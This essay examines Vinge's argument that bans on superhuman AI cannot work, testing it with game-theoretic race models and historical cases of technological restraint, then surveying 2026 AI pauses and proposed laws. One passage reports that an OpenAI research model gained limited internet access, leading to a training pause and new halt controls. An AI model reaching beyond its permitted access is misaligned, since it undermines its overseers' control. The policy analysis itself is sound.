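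The argument that others will get the technology first applies to a partial ban. A country that stops alone gives up an advantage and may not prevent anything. If all countries stopped together, no government would be left to take the lead. To show that a joint ban would also fail, Vinge needed to explain why frightened governments could not agree, or why they could not control the companies and people in their own territory, and he explained neither. Near the end of his argument, he attributed the Singularity to humans' "natural competitiveness" and the possibilities inherent in technology, which restates the claim without defending it.

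Drexler, whom Vinge criticised over confinement, held much the same view of bans and had argued for it in more detail. He wrote in *Engines of Creation* that competition makes stopping "virtually impossible". Others will carry on if individual researchers refuse to do the work, and citizens who persuade one country to suppress it may hand the lead to a more repressive state. He thought unilateral nuclear disarmament made some sense, because nuclear weapons can't directly occupy a country or rule its people. But a state with advanced AI and nanotechnology might be able to do both, and no resistance movement could hope to defeat it.

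Drexler considered a verified worldwide ban more promising, but he saw two obstacles that nuclear arms control did not face. Nuclear technology is distinct from other activities because it requires particular isotopes of rare metals, while AI grows out of ordinary computing in small steps, each with its own medical, military or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Reactors and weapons systems are also large enough for inspectors to find, but software is intangible. Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that some hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough.

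Vinge also rejected enforcement by conquest. One power would have to occupy enemies armed with nuclear weapons, monitor the whole world permanently and refrain from developing the technology itself. He did think opposition to particular advances could be useful if people used it to delay the dangerous ones until defences were ready.

The point about the missing line is still strong. The example of a hacker in a basement is less convincing now, because companies train the leading AI systems in enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. That could become less reassuring over time, as better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power.

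### Who gains from a machine nobody controls?

Vinge's argument that governments would keep pursuing superhuman machines despite their fear also conflicts with his argument about confinement. If nobody can control such a machine, a government that builds one doesn't gain a weapon and is in about as much danger as its enemies. A government that understood this would have little reason to build one first.

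Vinge can answer that his argument concerns "every advance in automation". Each ordinary advance gives its owner something useful. Only the last one, which creates a mind beyond control, does not, and people may not know which advance is the last. Vinge imagined researchers who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. Drexler's missing line has the same effect, because governments that agree on the danger may still disagree about how close they are to it.

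Put this way, the competition claim is more plausible. Rivals might take one profitable step after another until they had built a machine that none of them would have chosen to build if they had foreseen it. But in that case, a ban is difficult partly because people don't know where the danger starts, and better measurements could reduce that ignorance.

### A game for two governments

A simple game shows how Vinge's two claims about bans differ. In it, two governments each decide whether to build a superhuman machine or abstain. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 2.

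Each government does better by building, whatever the other does. Building gives it 4 instead of 3 if the other abstains, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. So both build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it supports what Vinge wrote about partial bans, because a government that abstains alone gets 1, the worst result in the game.

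These payoffs do not yet account for the fear of a catastrophe. To include it, suppose that if anyone builds, both governments suffer the same expected loss, *D*, whether they built or abstained. *D* is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. The table gives one government's payoffs without this loss and with *D* at 4.

| Choice | Other abstains, no loss | Other builds, no loss | Other abstains, *D* = 4 | Other builds, *D* = 4 |
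|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Build | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Building is no longer always better. A government that expects the other to abstain should now abstain too, because 3 is better than 0. One that expects the other to build should still build, because abstaining would give up its share of the benefits without making the catastrophe less likely. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both governments abstain, neither has a reason to switch, but the same is true if both build.

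The choice therefore depends on how much a government trusts the other to abstain. Let *q* be the probability that the other government abstains. Abstaining has an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *D*), and building has (4 − *D*)*q* + (2 − *D*)(1 − *q*). The first minus the second is *qD* − 1, so a government should abstain if *q* is greater than 1/*D*.

The threshold is 50% at *D* = 2, 25% at *D* = 4 and 10% at *D* = 10. If *D* is 1 or less, a government never does better by abstaining, even when it is certain that the other will abstain. Governments that fear the machine more therefore need less trust in each other to abstain. This is close to the opposite of Vinge's claim that deadly fear would make no difference.

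Vinge could still be right about what would happen, because the governments might not trust each other even that much. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first, and in the game a government that thinks its rival is bound to build will build too. If the essay persuades readers that a ban must fail, a ban becomes slightly more likely to fail.

### What could make abstaining harder

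The result depends on how much a government loses by falling behind. In the table, a government that abstains while the other builds scores only one point less than if it had built too. Suppose it scores three points less, because whoever builds first can dominate the other for good. The threshold then becomes 3/(*D* + 2), which is 50% at *D* = 4 instead of 25%. Drexler thought that a rough military balance could once survive a technological lag of several years, but that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal.

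A country that held back would lose less in a soft takeoff. In his 1998 reply to Sandberg, Vinge expected new technologies to be so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. This supports his claim about competition, because it suggests that nobody could hold out for long. But it also means that a country that held back could catch up quickly if the technology turned out to be safe.

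Abstaining is much harder to justify when there are more players. Suppose there are ten other possible builders, any one of whom has the same effect as the single rival in the first game, with *D* at 4. A government should abstain only if the chance that all ten hold back is above 25%. If their decisions are independent and equally likely, each must have at least an 87% chance of holding back, since 0.87 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.25. With a hundred others, each must have a chance of nearly 99%. Vinge's "someone else" is therefore a more serious problem when many people could build the technology than when only a few organisations have the means and their governments can control them.

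The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If a second project instead raises the expected loss by more than one point, a government does better to abstain even when its rival builds. If *D* is also above 1, abstaining is better whatever the rival does, so neither government needs to trust the other.

In most versions, though, fear turns the problem into one of trust and verification. Inspections can make each side more confident that the other is abstaining, and the risk of being caught discourages secret building. Vinge didn't discuss inspections or other ways frightened governments might reassure each other. He also ignored past attempts at restraint, some of which succeeded.

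Seven years earlier, Drexler had argued that verifying a ban would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and intimately, which would bring the two sides as close together as the most thorough cooperation. He concluded that they might do better to develop the technology jointly. Joint projects give both sides a visible goal, while arms control makes each side try to hinder the other. He cited the joint American and Soviet space mission of the mid-1970s as an example. But he doubted that equal shares would be enough, since two gunmen with their weapons drawn are equally powerful and the one who shoots first may still win.

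The physicist Mark Gubrud was similarly cautious in a paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology, now in the Foresight Institute's archives. He expected warning and decision times to shrink and power balances to shift abruptly. He thought arms control with verification and transparency might keep the peace, but that it would need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if nations kept challenging each other. His pessimism is more useful than Vinge's because he identifies what an agreement would have to withstand.

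### When everybody races

If nobody abstains from building AI, teams can still choose how carefully to build it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team's ability to build AI is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

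A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also takes on more risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its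 own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster and it has less reason to be careful.

The results also depend on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no abilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
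| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher *μ*, which makes ability matter more than cutting corners. Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk too, but it can raise it when each team knows only its own ability. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 4.0% to 4.7%, because only the weaker teams cut corners and a weak team is more likely to win against one rival than against four.

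Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which illustrates in numbers why Drexler's comfortable lead matters.

The finding complicates the case for inspection. Governments that want to abstain need to know whether their rivals are building, but the inspectors who find this out may also learn how far each side has got. If the agreement later fails, both sides will race with better information. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can interfere with the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Inspectors might reduce the problem by reporting only whether a country has kept to a limit, though they would find it hard to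 keep everything else they saw from their own governments.

The model is simple, and it assumes some of what Vinge had to prove. Nobody can drop out of the race, precautions always slow a team down and there is only one prize. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion proposed several variations, including one with a government regulator. Despite its simplicity, the model improves on Vinge's argument about rules. He expected competition always to favour the dangerous machines, but in the model it can lead to anything from complete safety to almost certain disaster, depending on the number of teams, their enmity, what they know and how much they gain by taking risks.

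The race between two military programmes that Vinge feared in 1998 is near the bad end of that range. He had agreed with Sandberg that wars and other physical disasters would probably do little to slow technology, but he wrote that a hard takeoff during an arms race "might be a real extinction event". In his scenario, each side thinks the first to succeed wins for good, so their enmity, *e*, is at least 1. Each side also knows from spying how far the other has got. In the final hours, neither has time to become more able, so the result depends almost entirely on who takes the bigger risk, which means *μ* is very low. With two teams, *e* at 1 and *μ* at 0.1, the model puts the chance of disaster at 97%. The chance would be just as high if each side knew only its own ability, so the danger comes from the enmity and the reward for taking risks.

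People can also change how much enmity there is between rivals, though Vinge wrote of natural competitiveness as if it were fixed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower the risk by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. They also recommend steering research toward kinds of AI in which teams gain little by cutting corners. Any of these would be one of the "initial conditions" that Vinge hoped people might set, and the best time to work on them is well before any team is close to finishing.

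## Has restraint held where a technology promised an advantage?

Vinge wrote that laws or customs against advances in automation merely assure "that someone else will get them first". This claim about how people behave can be tested against history. By 1993 governments had restricted weapons, medicines and experiments for decades, and they and scientists have added more restrictions since.

### What would refute the claim?

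Vinge predicts that somebody will get the forbidden technology despite the ban, and that the ban will achieve nothing else. The first prediction would be refuted if people knew how to build a banned technology that offered somebody a large advantage, but nobody built it while the ban lasted. The second is easier to refute, because a ban that delays a technology by twenty years has achieved something even if somebody builds it afterwards.

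The evidence can mislead in both directions. A defender of Vinge can always reply that a technology nobody built can't have been very tempting, so there must be evidence of the temptation apart from whether the technology was built. A ban can also look successful for years because the people breaking it keep their work secret. Vinge wrote only about automation, so cases from weapons and medicine test his reasoning about incentives, not his exact claim.

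Restraint also comes in degrees. Delay means that people get a technology later than they could have. Conditional restraint means that they hold back until they have met some requirement, such as evidence of safety. Permanent relinquishment means that they give it up for good, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000 for some of the most dangerous technologies.

| Technology | Advantage at stake | Rule | Means of checking | Result so far |
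|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Mass killing of people, animals or crops | 1972 treaty against developing or keeping them | No inspections | The United States stopped, but the Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Nuclear weapons | Deterring or coercing other countries | 1968 treaty that accepts only five nuclear-armed states | Inspections of civilian nuclear material, weak at first | Ten countries have built them |
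| Cloned or gene-edited children | Control over inherited traits | National laws and medical norms | Medical oversight, and the children themselves | No confirmed clones and three known edited children |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Possibly a cheaper way to make long-lasting drugs | Scientists' recommendation | Scrutiny by funders and colleagues | Too early to test |

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

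The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain then proposed a treaty that would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. This grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such effort ever.

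The director of one facility defected in 1989. American and British officials then pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed, but when Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

The ban on biological weapons is the case that best supports Vinge. The United States kept to it, the Soviet Union broke it for two decades, and without inspectors nobody could prove the violation. But American restraint did not create the Soviet programme, which began in 1928, when no other country had one. Nor did the Soviet Union get the weapons "first". Leitenberg writes that almost every direction of later Soviet research followed one already visible in the American programme.

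The secret programme also brought less of an advantage than Vinge's argument would suggest. Its delivery systems threatened Europe and China but could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The United States could give up biological weapons and still deter an attack with nuclear ones. A country that gave up superhuman machines might have no comparable protection.

After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to send the Soviet Union false messages that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the messages did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Even so, inspections might have helped Soviet intelligence, which had no reliable way to tell a real renunciation from a pretended one. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the treaty's members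 were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026.

### Nuclear weapons: most who looked did not build

Few technologies have offered governments a clearer advantage than nuclear weapons. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts some 31 countries that have at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen started one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So about two-thirds of the governments that considered the bomb never got it. The historian Wellerstein notes that South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s.

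The treaty does not fully explain this restraint. An article on the history site Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Kincade, in a paper for the US Air Force, argues that domestic political decisions explain restraint at least as well as supplier countries' efforts to control exports. This makes the case more awkward for Vinge's argument, because it means that some governments decided on their own that they were better off without a weapon their rivals might acquire.

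Rivals also cooperated. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes the spread of the bomb to dealings among suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", states that try to stop the trade. During their own arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union together blocked one of the routes by which other countries might have obtained the bomb. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for such cooperation may be eroding. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have also found it hard to agree on anything new. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that their May 2026 meeting ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022.

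Nuclear history still gives little reason to expect restraint from the first builder. The United States developed the bomb during a world war, partly for fear that Germany would get it, and other governments began to limit its spread only afterwards. If each extra arsenal adds some danger, a rule that stops 21 of 31 interested governments is a considerable success, but the same record would be a failure for superhuman machines if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

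### Edited children and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has shown convincing evidence of a cloned human child. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of people, even though doing so could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

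The temptation is weaker than it sounds, however. A government that tried to breed better scientists would wait more than twenty years for results, and few politicians are interested in an advantage that would arrive long after they left office. The attempt would also carry a high risk of miscarriages and deformities.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. He Jiankui was the "someone else" in Vinge's argument, who gets there first when others hold back, but his announcement didn't start a race. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, even though discussions of AI often cast China as the country that will go ahead if others stop.

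Scientists called for restraint on mirror-image bacteria before anyone could build them. The proteins in living things consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working toward mirror life.

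They thought the capability was at least a decade away, so they have not yet been seriously tempted to abandon their restraint. Chemists can also make individual mirror-image molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and might be useful as drugs, without making a whole bacterium, so they can keep much of the benefit while giving up only the dangerous part. Vinge thought of each advance in automation as something people either took or lost to a rival, and he didn't consider that a safer substitute might provide most of the benefit.

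### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts has looked for such cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project's first three studies cover nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet).

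Large countries have not used geoengineering to cool the planet, despite the large estimated gains. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming at a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with a worldwide benefit of roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone could gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, several times what it would pay. These countries say that too little research exists to show the method is safe, and opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back that research.

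Nuclear power shows that a country can keep an expensive restriction even when its neighbours don't have one. Italy banned nuclear power stations while France built many. In the United States, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety regulation made the plants about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about how to build them cheaply, so restricting the technology's use also slowed its development.

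The same study suggests why regulators can resist such large sums. They take the blame when something they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and little blame for refusing something useful. This can make them too cautious. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

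AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, so its collection can't show how common restraint is. It can still refute a claim as general as Vinge's. The researchers instead question whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Cleaner air or an earlier vaccine benefits whole populations, but a company may be able to collect only a small part of that benefit.

Some of these norms are also fragile. For decades climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

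### Why AI may be harder to hold back

AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A company that sells a better model collects the money itself. The military gains from AI could also be much larger than those from biological weapons, and they would come much sooner than those from genetically edited children.

Monitoring is harder too. An inspector can recognise a nuclear power station long before it is complete, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. To tell which it is, inspectors would need access to the computers or the staff, and Soviet and American negotiators removed that kind of access from the biological weapons treaty.

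AI is also no longer at an early stage. AI Impacts found that scientists have the most influence over a technology while few people work on it. Mirror biology is still a small field, but vast numbers of researchers work on AI, many of them have built careers on it, and some of the world's richest companies are developing it.

Grace doubts that the gains from a truly dangerous AI are real. She argues that refusing to build a machine that would probably kill its builders takes no more self-sacrifice than refusing to eat sand, which people everywhere do without a treaty. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), she also argues that the AI itself may win the race.

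This answers Vinge only for people who already believe in the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% may still think the advantage is worth pursuing. People disagree widely about the risk, whereas they readily agreed that a nuclear explosion was dangerous.

### AI: calls to stop, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

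In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Hinton and Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. More than a year later, no major government has adopted the prohibition, and the leading companies have kept building more capable systems.

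Both episodes fit Vinge's expectations, but they don't test his claim about bans, because there was no ban. The signatories had no power over the companies, and any company that stopped would not have known whether its rivals would follow. The episodes show that appeals alone did not hold back a competitive industry.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for Vinge, since the company had promised more than its rivals. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still gives a reason much like Vinge's. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic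 would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### AI: what companies and governments held back in 2026

The second half of 2026 looks different. On 8 September, as Klainerman recounts, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused AI companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days. Klainerman describes OpenAI as continuing to race, and it announced its Navier–Stokes result that same day. Twelve days later it stopped training its most capable models for a time. That was one of four occasions in 2026 when a company or a government held back an advanced model or the work on one:

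| Who acted | What they held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Anthropic's two most advanced models | 12 June to 1 July |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks from 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced on 30 November |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the eleven-day pause in September followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company resumed only after changing its methods. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI therefore gave up some time for a safer process. This counts against the idea that competition never leaves room for caution, though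 the pause was too short to show what would happen if a company stopped for a year.

In June the government used its export controls, which are meant for deciding which foreigners may receive American technology. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the result a "White House shutdown". An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. When a government restricts rivals together, each risks less by holding back. But the government acted by executive power and for less than three weeks, and the order behind its testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company can't rely on it to treat competitors the same way next time.

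Amodei announced Anthropic's November pause in his essay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the business, although one day's trading is weak evidence. Nolan also reports that the pause came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who were once among the company's closest allies. Twelve days earlier, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the commitments the company had dropped in February.

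A pause in releases doesn't stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Limits on the use of nuclear power slowed its development because builders learned by building. But AI companies can learn a great deal by using unreleased models in their own research, which is also where an intelligence explosion would begin. In its October roadmap, Anthropic treats the speed of research and the release of dangerous models as separate policy questions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

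### Can law make restraint last?

Amodei wants American law to require tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and "speed limits" that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments took a small step toward coordination in September, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

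Three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, compares them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

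None of these proposals is law. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which could be too late if Christiano is right that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year unless somebody slows it down. A law would bind all American companies, but it would not by itself restrain companies abroad.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He has a stake in this theory, since it justifies building a leading AI company. The theory is also more plausible for practices that are easy to adopt than for a long pause, and he admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose progress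 pushes everyone else to go faster.

### How much time would be enough?

The historical cases show that people can delay valuable technologies for decades. They are much weaker evidence that people can give up a technology permanently. The biological weapons treaty has been in force for only half a century, and a single generation of scientists could reverse the norm against editing children. Grace quotes Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify how long this would take, which could be two years or two hundred.

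Grace argues that delaying AI by even a year would be valuable, because safety researchers would have more time to work, governments might change their minds or their relations with one another, and the public would have more time to respond to new evidence. She suspects that people who worry about AI often treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless. She also points out that societies have often slowed technologies by much more than a year or two.

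Delay can have drawbacks. Computing power and ideas may build up during a pause, so that progress jumps when the pause ends. Safety researchers may also learn most from systems that are close to dangerous, in which case it is best to slow down late. Grace takes both possibilities seriously and knows of no decisive analysis of either. The second is a reason for conditional restraint, in which developers stop at a defined level of danger until they can show that the next step is safe.

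Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms did something similar in the 1970s. They agreed to a moratorium, then met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. The 2025 statement also asks for conditional restraint, although it uses the word "prohibition". So far AI developers have mostly tried short delays. They have not shown that they would keep to a condition that took years to meet while a rival went ahead.

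### Does believing in the race create it?

Fisher and Severini write that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. On this view, the essay's claim about bans helped cause what it described, because each competitor that hurried gave the others evidence that the claim was correct.

Vinge's defenders can reply that the incentives existed before the belief that the Singularity is inevitable. Companies want better products and armies want better weapons, whether or not anyone has heard of the Singularity. The belief can't explain why a business would pay for software that answers its customers more cheaply, though it might help to explain why investors and governments spend enormous sums on systems that don't exist yet, and why each fears being second.

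Fear of a dangerous technology can also help limit its spread. From the beginning of the nuclear age, officials worried that civilian reactors would lead to more nuclear-armed states. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that this worry produced policies that made secret weapons programmes easier to detect and sanctions more costly. It calls the prediction at least partly "a self-defeating prophecy".

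The difference is whether people thought they could change the outcome. The officials acted because they believed that nuclear weapons would spread unless somebody did. Vinge told his readers that progress would continue even if every government feared it, which gives a government little reason to try to stop it. Warnings that superhuman AI is close need not feed the race. Coxon's warning in September, for example, led to talk in Washington of aggressive federal oversight.

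Whether a pause is feasible depends heavily on a few people. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would be enough to slow AI considerably, though she admits she has little evidence. Amodei is one of those leaders, so when he judges a pause infeasible, he is partly predicting what he and his competitors will choose to do.
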